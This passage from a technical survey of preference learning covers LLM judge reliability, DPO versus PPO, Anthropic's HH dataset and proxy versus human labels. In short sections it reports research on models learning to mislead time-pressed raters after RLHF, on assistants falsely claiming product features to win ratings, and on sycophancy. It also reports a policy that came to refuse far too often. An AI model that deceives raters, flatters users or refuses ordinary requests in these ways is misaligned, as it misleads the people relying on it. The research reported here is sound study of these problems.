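Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than GPT-4o at spotting wrong answers, with a share of correct verdicts on JudgeBench 29 points higher, but its agreement with people was less than two points higher. All 21 judges agreed with people between 79% and 85% of the time on MT-Bench. This is probably partly because people disagree with one another about open-ended answers, so no judge could match all their labels. Agreement of about 85% may therefore be near the limit for this dataset, and it cannot show which of two strong judges is better.

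The κ column is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) contains an extreme example of why this matters. A model judge had to decide whether 105 responses described something faithfully. It called all of them faithful, so it agreed with the authors on 102 and missed the three that were not. Its agreement was 97%, but its κ was zero.

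Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between agreement and κ on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but this can explain only part of the gap. If two answers win equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70, well above the best κ of 0.51. The agreement figures exclude comparisons that people called ties, while κ appears to include them. If so, much of the remaining gap comes from model judges and people disagreeing about when two answers are equally good.

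Position bias in the table is how far the share of verdicts favouring the response in one position is from 50%, after the judge has seen each pair in both orders. Repeating the test does not expose this bias, because a judge that consistently prefers one position will give the same verdicts again. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time and was the most biased judge.

Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests that length bias has shrunk since 2023. However, they tested the judges with one set of instructions, on existing responses. If training doubles the length of a policy's responses, as DPO did for Park and colleagues, the resulting pairs may be unlike any in that test.

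Agreement can be much lower on specialised questions. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared model judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a majority vote of three model judges matched them 69% of the time (±9 points). Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people 84% of the time on MT-Bench, so a judge's record on general chat is weak evidence of how it will do on a new kind of query. Agreement also depends on the choice of judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models, and 18 of them failed to reach a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings.

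### Correcting judge labels with a human sample

If people label a small random sample of the comparisons, researchers can measure the judge's error and subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. For a win rate, it amounts to

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs + (people's win rate − judge's win rate on the pairs that both labelled)

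Suppose a judge compares 5,000 pairs and picks the new method in 60% of them. People and the judge both label another 300 pairs, and the new method wins 55% by the human labels and 61% by the judge's. The judge overstates the win rate by 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 54%. The correction works whatever the cause of the error, provided the 300 pairs are representative of the 5,000.

Correcting the judge's win rate with human labels saves fewer labels than one might hope. If the judge and people agree on 80% of the pairs, the corrected win rate has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the 300 human labels alone. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight and reduces the error to 2.3 points, about what 450 human labels would give. The judge's roughly 5,000 verdicts therefore add only as much precision as about 150 more human labels.

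With unlimited judge labels, the refined version multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If both methods win equally often, 80% agreement gives a ρ of 0.6 and a multiplier of 1.6. Agreement of 85%, the highest Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench, gives a multiplier just under 2.

Dorner and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This affects the newest models most, because a clearly better judge is unlikely to exist. A cheap judge still saves money when a rough answer is enough, but researchers who want a precise, unbiased win rate need at least half the human labels they would need without a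 judge, and possibly nearly all of them.

### Correcting the training labels

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to training. Their debiased version of DPO computes the usual loss on all the AI-labelled pairs. On the pairs that people have also labelled, it computes the loss once with each set of labels, then subtracts the average difference from the usual loss. Their second method, which does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, corrects the estimated probability that people prefer one response to another. In the theory for debiased DPO, the error due to scarce human labels grows with the square root of ν/n, where ν is the rate at which the AI and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement therefore halves the number of human labels needed for the same guarantee.

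In most of the experiments, the "biased" labels were correct ones that the team had flipped at random with a probability of 40%. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, also tested on random flips, but they give a more general formula that shows what such flips leave out. If a share η of people prefer response A, the share of labels that favour A is

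q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η)

where ε₀ is the probability of flipping a label that favoured A and ε₁ the probability of flipping one that favoured B. Suppose A is a concise response that 60% of people prefer to B, a long one. If both flip rates are 40%, A's share falls to 52% and A is still ahead. Now suppose the labeller has a bias towards length, so that ε₀ is 40% but ε₁ is only 5%. A's share falls to 38%, and the labels favour the wrong response. Only 26% of the labels are wrong in this case, compared with 40% under random flips, but they do more damage.

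Xia and colleagues' correction is designed for biases of this kind and can handle them in theory, but the experiments flip labels at random, which does not test this. They show that the correction makes good use of a few clean labels when the rest are noisy.

In a further, more informative experiment, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, labeled pairs of dialogue responses, and a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-30B, stood in for the human. The two models disagreed on 38% of pairs, close to the 40% rate used for the random flips. The table shows win rates on dialogue at temperature 0.1.

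| Source of unreliable labels | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The correction helped in both cases but closed much less of the gap when the errors came from a real model. This may be because a real model's errors are systematic, though the two experiments also used different response pairs and different final judges. The second row also doesn't show how well the method recovers human preferences, because Qwen3-30B both supplied the trusted labels and judged the results. In an experiment on summaries, the team instead used Qwen3-30B as the unreliable labeller and another model as the trusted one.

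A real judge's bias may depend on the length, style or quality of the responses, so it also matters which pairs people label. Random flips are equally common in all kinds of pairs, so any human-labelled sample can be used to estimate their rate. Xia and colleagues allow for bias that varies between pairs by giving more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. However, their debiased DPO experiments with random flips drew both sets from the same pool, so they did not need this weighting.

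The DPO paper's human study shows how much a model judge's error can vary with the pairs it compares. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate 4 points lower than human raters did, and gave the fine-tuned model one 11 points lower, although the task, the judge and the opposing policy were the same. A correction measured only on the DPO pairs would have raised the fine-tuned model's win rate from 32% to 36%, still well below the 43% from human raters.

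## Human preference data in single-turn dialogue

When someone asks an assistant how to end a friendship, there is no reference text to check the answer against. One rater may want a script for the conversation, another a few questions about what went wrong, and neither is mistaken. The best answer for the person asking may also be bad for someone else. No program can compute the true reward for such a query, so an experimenter cannot plot a reward–KL frontier as on IMDb. The evidence has to come from people's choices, so it matters how researchers collected them.

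### How Anthropic collected the labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the HH data was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, which offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response counts as preferred in training. The conversation then continued from the response they picked.

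Bai and colleagues left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined, hoping that varied data and many people's intuitions would be worth as much as a smaller set of carefully checked labels. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their summary labellers to apply the researchers' standards. Bai and colleagues instead selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who write interesting conversations also judge responses well. When they made this selection, about 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data, so a policy trained on HH may learn the tastes of a fairly small group.

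The project produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons, so the dataset probably contains around 40,000 conversations, far fewer than the number of transcripts. Most responses came from models with 52 billion parameters at various stages of training. The team dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference and treated all the others as equally strong.

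On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had reported 77% agreement on summaries. The 63% figure does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with one another, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. As a rough guide, if every comparison has a better response, and researchers and crowdworkers identify it independently and equally often, 63% agreement means that each group identifies it about 75% of the time. In open-ended dialogue, though, some of the disagreement probably reflects different tastes rather than mistakes.

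### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which response people considered less harmful. A model trained mainly on harmlessness data also did much worse than chance at predicting which response people considered more helpful. A reward model trained on both kinds of data learned to favour helpful responses to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models performed better on the mixed data.

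A dataset's composition can upset this balance. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) experimented with SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They first removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then also those in which both were safe. After the second step, every remaining pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, so the labels gave no reason to prefer a useful answer to a refusal, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. Its helpfulness score fell from 5.88 to −8.04, while the share of safe responses rose only from 92.6% to 94.9%.

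HH has a subtler imbalance, because crowdworkers trying to provoke harm steered each conversation towards worse responses. As a result, the harmlessness data contains many choices between a bad response and a worse one. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to let users steer towards the better response.

### Checking for overoptimisation without a true reward

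Bai and colleagues had no gold reward, so they looked for overoptimisation by splitting their comparisons into two halves and fitting a reward model to each. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave clearly higher scores. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation.

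This check shows where a policy exploits the quirks of one fitted reward model. Because the same people labelled both halves of the data, both reward models would learn the raters' biases, so the check cannot show where the policy exploits those biases.

### The DPO paper's dialogue test

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to single queries with the responses people had preferred. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, so that the reference policy would give responses like those in the dataset a reasonable probability, and then applied DPO.

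The baselines were the fine-tuned model, the original Pythia-2.8B with two example conversations in its prompt, and best-of-128 applied to the fine-tuned model. Sampling more than 128 responses did not improve results further. With each method at its best temperature, DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better. It was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

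Rafailov and colleagues did not compare their method directly with PPO on HH. They tried a public model that others had trained on HH with PPO, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the original Pythia-2.8B. They therefore treated best-of-128 as a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance", on the grounds that both methods optimise the same reward and that the TL;DR results supported the substitution.

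Best-of-128 is a weak substitute for PPO because its KL divergence from the base policy is at most about 3.9 nats, and because PPO reached a somewhat higher peak score than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The dialogue test supports the claim that DPO can match a compute-intensive sampling method on HH, but it provides little evidence about whether DPO beats a well-tuned PPO run.

The win over the dataset's preferred responses also calls for cautious interpretation. Most of those responses came from models nearly twenty times the size of Pythia-2.8B, and a person had chosen each over an alternative. DPO may have improved the small model a great deal, but GPT-4 may also have favoured its responses for their length, since Park and colleagues found that DPO roughly doubled response length on HH. More than a quarter of the HH comparisons come from attempts to elicit harmful responses,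 and GPT-4 judged only which response was more helpful, so on those queries a policy could win by complying where the preferred response had declined.

### Tuned PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO by training Llama-2-7B on HH with each method and scoring the responses with an OpenAssistant reward model that they had not used in training. They also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses, labels them with a learned reward model and trains on the resulting pairs. For PPO, they tested three refinements: rescaling the training signal within each batch, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference policy toward the trained one.

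| Method | OpenAssistant reward on HH |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no preference training | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO, basic version | 0.706 |
| PPO with all three refinements | 0.718 |

On HH, the basic version of PPO already led DPO by 0.095 and the refinements added only 0.012, although the paper is often summarised as showing that PPO wins when properly tuned. The refinements mattered far more for programming, where automated tests supply an exact reward. On introductory problems from the APPS dataset, the model solved 38.6% before PPO, 18.0% after the basic version and 44.4% after the refined version.

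The KL penalty β, an ordinary setting, had a larger effect on dialogue than all three refinements. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.2, PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's fell from 0.611 to 0.597. A team that chose the higher value would have found little difference between the methods.

Training on fresh responses raised DPO's reward by 0.067, which closed more than 60% of its gap to the best PPO result. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO and iterative DPO also learn from proxy preferences, in the form of a reward model's scores of new responses. Much of PPO's advantage on HH may therefore come from using a reward model to extend the human labels to new responses.

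Data coverage made a difference of similar size. When trained on only the first batch of helpfulness data instead of all of HH, PPO scored 0.602 and DPO scored 0.544, barely above the fine-tuned model. PPO with the smaller dataset did slightly worse than DPO with the full one.

These scores come from a reward model, which may score responses similarly to the reward models used in PPO and iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared responses directly. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of responses to 100 queries in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. In the human evaluation, four people judged each pair.

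| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Tie | Other method wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO and DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| PPO and iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

PPO led in every comparison, but with 100 queries, a 12-point lead has a standard error of about 8 points. PPO's 16-point lead over ordinary DPO in the human ratings is more convincing, while its 5-point lead over iterative DPO could easily be chance. When GPT-4 instead compared each method's responses with the dataset's preferred responses, PPO won 57% of the time and both versions of DPO won 55%. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with about 35% expected by chance.

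PPO probably has an advantage over ordinary DPO on HH, but its size is uncertain and fresh data removes much of it. The results suggest that the public PPO model did poorly because of its particular training run, not because PPO is unsuited to dialogue. They do not show that moving from film reviews to dialogue reversed the ranking of the two methods, because Xu and colleagues did not repeat the IMDb or TL;DR experiments with their version of PPO.

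Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's advantage partly to how DPO treats responses that appear in no preference pair. They prove that any policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies do too, including some that favour these responses. In PPO, the KL penalty acts directly on whatever the policy generates. On SafeRLHF, only 55.4% of DPO's responses were safe when it started from a model whose outputs were unlike the dataset. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset raised this to 71.8%, and two rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.7%, but the policy was still much less helpful than PPO's.

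Later comparisons also suggest that the data matters more than the algorithm. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) kept the DPO training procedure fixed and changed only the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.1 on 14 benchmarks before preference training and between 50.2 and 54.0 afterwards, depending on which of five datasets it was trained on. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and code, so they do not show which model people would rather talk to.

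The dispute has faded without being fully resolved. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call DPO a standard baseline. Researchers can therefore establish a method on HH by showing that it beats DPO, without comparing it with a well-run PPO policy.

### Models that still rank the pairs wrongly

A natural test of whether a model has learned HH's preferences is whether it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the share of pairs that pass this test "ranking accuracy". They found that most preference-tuned models scored below 60% on several common preference datasets. On a sample of 1,000 pairs from the HH test data, four such models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr-7B-DPO, scored 46% to 47%.

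Response length helps explain why these models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A long response usually has a lower probability than a short one because it contains more tokens, and preferred responses in HH are slightly longer on average. Adjusted for length, the four models' scores were 51% to 53%, so they had not simply learned the opposite of what people prefer. Models without preference training had similar scores under both measures.

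Part of the explanation lies in the objective. If a share α of raters prefer y⁺ to y⁻, perfect training with DPO or PPO gives

π*(y⁺|x) / π*(y⁻|x) = π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1 and three quarters of raters preferring y⁺, the last factor is about 59,000. Because probabilities multiply over tokens, two 75-token responses can differ in probability by this factor if their average log-probabilities differ by only 0.15 per token. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than this factor, even the ideal policy ranks the pair incorrectly.

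The objective alone does not explain the low scores. On another dataset with four human votes per pair, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would usually give a ranking accuracy above 90%, but actual models reached only 40% to 54%. They then trained three models on HH with DPO. By the time validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that Pythia-2.8B initially ranked in the wrong order. DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

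The DPO loss on a pair starts at 0.69. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response e²⁰ times as probable as the preferred one, a log-probability difference of 0.27 per token over 75 tokens. With β at 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall to 0.13 before the preferred response becomes the more probable one. For a factor of e⁵⁰, the loss has to fall below 0.007. The average loss can therefore fall substantially while most rankings stay the same.

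Preference training can succeed even when ranking accuracy is low, because users see the responses a policy generates, and those can improve without any change in how it ranks two responses from another model. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and GPT-4 win rate rose together early in DPO training. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even while the loss on test data was still improving. A better fit to HH's human labels therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, so developers have to judge new responses.

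### How reliable the HH labels are

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined what a reward model learns from HH. They compared two versions of a 435-million-parameter OpenAssistant reward model, one trained on other data and one also trained on HH. Training on HH raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%, but it still disagreed with the labels on 26% of the 160,800 pairs.

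To investigate these disagreements, the team had GPT-4 Turbo label each response as helpful or not and as harmless or not, then derived a preference from the labels.

| Reward model and human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training on HH | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only after | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed only before | 8% | 47% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |

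When the reward model persistently disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo usually did not support that label either. Revel and colleagues attribute part of this to noisy or ambiguous labels. That is plausible, but the two models might also share a standard of helpfulness that differs from the crowdworkers'. GPT-4 Turbo also counted as agreeing only if it rated the human-preferred response strictly better, so some of the apparent disagreements may be ties.

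If people split 74 to 26 on a typical pair, a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would disagree with 26% of the labels. A 26% disagreement rate therefore would not by itself prove that anything was wrong. HH records only one choice per pair, so nobody can tell from the dataset which labels are mistakes and which are minority opinions.

The labels contain much of what Anthropic wanted. Before training on HH, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other features being equal, and afterwards it scored it 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. However, when the team rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to contradict the human preference, so its scores were still sensitive to style.

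Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2025) audited HH in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* by reading samples, running automated checks and training models on the data. They concluded that poorly defined concepts and low-quality items could make models behave more safely towards some demographic groups than others.

Newer datasets have similar rates of disagreement. Djuhera and colleagues used an independent reward model to score the pairs in five of them. In four, the reward model scored the preferred response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. GPT-4 had labelled one of these four, UltraFeedback, so replacing people with a model does not remove the disagreement. The fifth dataset consisted of programming problems and had fewer disagreements, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to recognise than bad advice.

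Djuhera and colleagues combined the reward scores with ratings of prompt quality and task type to select pairs from all five datasets. Their selection was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and produced better results on key benchmarks. Selecting by reward score alone was not enough. It would also be risky on human data, because deleting every label that conflicts with a reward model's scores makes the dataset increasingly reflect the reward model's preferences.

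### What raters prefer and what helps them

Even a perfectly recorded human choice is only a proxy for what benefits the person. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, although they could have checked each link with one click.

The reward models made similar mistakes. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest one chose the better response 86% of the time. In its three most confident errors, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. One of these answers, about how American presidential elections work, was presented as coming from a government website and gave the number of electors as 270. There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. Anthropic's researchers had written this answer, so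 it was unlike the text the reward model had learned from, but a hurried human reader could easily make the same mistake.

Human preference labels can also reward a policy for agreeing with users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed helpfulness comparisons from HH and found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. In further tests, people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one.

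Optimisation can make raters err more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people limited time to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people judged its answers correct more often, so a win rate from the same raters would have shown an improvement. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

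Advice is also hard to rate because its value depends on what happens after the rater chooses. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS*, using simulated consultations about purchases, restaurants and courses. In ordinary RLHF, the rater has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. For example, an assistant may get a good rating by falsely saying that a product has the feature a customer needs. The researchers instead showed the rater a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. Policies trained this way, with either PPO or DPO, served users' goals better than policies trained with ordinary RLHF, including in an evaluation with people.

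This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, although the consultations had clearer outcomes than most conversations do. The result of relationship advice, for example, is much harder to simulate. HH contains no outcomes, so a method can reproduce its labels perfectly without anyone learning whether the advice worked. The remaining gap, between the labels and how well the advice worked, is label error in the earlier decomposition.

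### What one exchange leaves out

HH consists largely of longer conversations, and restricting the test to single exchanges discards most of them. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted choices slightly better in the first exchange than in later ones, so single-turn tests use the part of the data where preferences are easiest to learn. Accuracy barely changed after the first exchange. But they measured accuracy on choices between two responses in conversations that had already taken place, which does not show how a policy's own early responses affect the rest of a conversation.

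A clarifying question may be less satisfying than an immediate answer but lead to a much better answer in the next turn. A rater who sees only the first response has to guess whether it will. Single-turn tests also don't show what happens when a user persists. The crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harmful responses could build on each one they got, but a single-turn test records only whether the first attempt succeeded.

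*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed when they received complete instructions in one message and when they received the same information over several. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower when the information arrived gradually. The models often guessed at details the user had not yet given, produced a full answer too early and kept relying on it after the user supplied them. Newer models may do better, but a single-turn win rate would not show it, and a judge who sees only the first response may reward a premature answer for looking complete.

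## Studies that compare proxy and human preferences directly

Most of the experiments so far used only proxy preferences or only human ones, so comparing the two kinds of preferences also requires accounting for differences in models, tasks and judges. A few teams have run the same procedure with both.

### Game-playing agents and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an early comparison, made before preference training was applied to language models. The team trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The team fitted a reward model to these choices, trained the agent against it, and kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. They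 then repeated the training with a synthetic labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true score.

On most of the robot tasks, where people made 700 comparisons per task, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The team suggests several reasons for the gap, including labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and the uneven pace of their work.

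Human labels did better than synthetic ones in two cases. For a walking robot called Ant, the team had asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this hint proved useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that moves at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely finds out what earns points. Contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent learn. But in Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each of these human results comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five runs.

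Rewarding partial progress can also backfire. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found that human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did about equally well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The paper attributes these failures mainly to labellers who tried to guide the agent step by step and so taught the reward model the wrong goal. Human labels therefore differ from synthetic ones in a way that randomly flipping synthetic labels cannot reproduce, and the difference can help or harm.

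Both studies measured success by the task's own score, so the synthetic labels were accurate and the human labels were an imperfect substitute. The experiments test how well people can communicate a goal explained to them in a sentence or two. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for excessive force from the robots' reward because people could not see force in a video clip. In dialogue, the proxy is the substitute for human judgment, so one cannot assume that the person is wrong when the two disagree.

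### A sentiment classifier against 5,000 human choices

Ziegler and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons for text. They trained one policy on a sentiment classifier's score and another on 5,000 human choices. For each choice, a labeller saw four continuations of a passage from a book and picked the most "positive and happy" one. Three labellers then compared the two policies on each of 1,024 passages, and the majority preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of them. If the labellers judged independently, a single labeller would prefer that policy about 69% of the time.

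The human labels were far less consistent than the classifier's. On this task the researchers agreed with the labellers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Training on the human labels still produced the policy that people preferred, probably because the classifier had learned from Amazon product reviews, which express positive feeling differently from fiction. As in the summarisation experiments, though, the same pool of labellers supplied the training choices and judged the results, so the 77% result shows only that the classifier was a poor substitute for these labellers.

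The two experiments also suggest different estimates of how many labels a developer needs. PPO needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices when the classifier supplied the labels. With human labels, 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000, and labellers preferred the policy trained on the larger set in only 52% of comparisons. A classifier score can reflect improvements too small for a reader to notice, so a proxy test may exaggerate the number of human labels a project needs. The classifier experiment also used a much smaller model, which may account for part of the difference.

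### Labels collected before or during training

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether collecting labels during training, which is expensive and complicated, improves the result. They compared policies trained on a fixed set of labels, all for responses from the starting model, with policies trained on labels that people supplied as the policy changed.

| Task | Labels per policy | Share preferring the policy trained on fresh labels |
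|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vividly descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| TL;DR summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, but its results table gives 64%. With either figure, a team that tested only on sentiment would have concluded that fresh labels were not worth collecting. People supplied the labels for every row of the table, so a proxy task can mislead even when the preferences are human. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks need so few labels because pretrained models already represent sentiment well.

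The summarisation results would be weak evidence on their own, because each policy comes from one training run and runs vary a lot. On TL;DR, for instance, the policy trained on 60,000 fresh labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons, which is hard to explain except by chance. The team warns that a similar gap in ROUGE scores between fresh and fixed labels could be mostly noise.

However, other experiments also suggest that fresh labels help. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Xu and colleagues also improved DPO's performance on HH by training it on new responses. The Pong labels were synthetic, so experiments with a proxy labeller can reveal the need for fresh labels if the task allows the policy to change enough.

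### AlpacaFarm: simulating the whole process

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers can choose between training methods using simulated labellers alone. They ran several methods twice, once with language models labelling the training pairs and judging the final responses, and once with crowdworkers doing both. The simulation succeeds if both versions rank the methods in the same order.

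Every method started from LLaMA 7B, which the team had fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This model generated pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions for the labellers to compare. The trained models then answered 805 single-turn instructions, and judges compared their answers with those of Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. These 805 instructions came from five public collections and ranged from the causes of the Great Depression to advice on neater handwriting.

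The simulated labels came from 13 annotators, of which five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. They differed in their prompts and examples, and two had instructions to favour long or short answers. The team also flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. They did this by replacing half the labels with random choices, about half of which would differ from the original label. This halved the cost, because the random choices were free. A thousand training labels cost $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. A thousand final judgments, which had no flips, cost $12.

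The team selected 16 crowdworkers whose answers on a qualification test agreed with the team's own more than 70% of the time. It later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That worker may have been guessing, but using GPT-4 as a check makes the human data slightly more like the simulation it is supposed to test.

The rank correlation between the simulated and human win rates was 0.98 over all systems. These include existing models such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. The team did not train these models, so their simulated and human win rates differ only in the judge. Over the systems the team did train, the correlation was 0.94. The published results give human win rates for only six of these, and with six systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower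 the correlation from 1 to 0.94.

Two of the six methods learned only from example answers, not preference labels, which leaves four for testing whether simulated preferences lead to the same conclusions as human ones. The table shows these four, along with DPO and the starting model. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n responses, and Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred response from each pair.

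| Method | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human | Gain over starting model, simulated | Gain over starting model, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested | +10.1 | not tested |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% | – | – |

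The four methods came out in the same order in the simulation and with human preferences, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The sizes of the gains agree less well. Expert iteration looked worthwhile in the simulation but barely helped with human preferences. Binary FeedME made no difference in the simulation but lowered the win rate by more than six points with human preferences. A developer can't tell from the order alone whether a method is worth using at all. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the smaller discrepancies could be due to chance.

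DPO tied with PPO in AlpacaFarm's simulation, but the team did not evaluate DPO with people, so the paper cannot help settle the dispute over which is better.

The simulated judges also gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61%, far above the 47% they gave the human-trained PPO model, while people rated ChatGPT slightly below PPO, at 53% compared with 55%. Dubois and colleagues attribute the low human rating to their request that ChatGPT keep its answers short. They also found that simulated judges prefer text from the model they run on, which may have raised ChatGPT's score because the judges partly ran on ChatGPT.

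### Equal agreement, different training

The team also tried a simpler simulation in which GPT-4, given a single prompt, was the only labeller. Its choices matched the majority view of three people about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. By the usual standard of agreement with the majority, GPT-4 was about as good as a human labeller.

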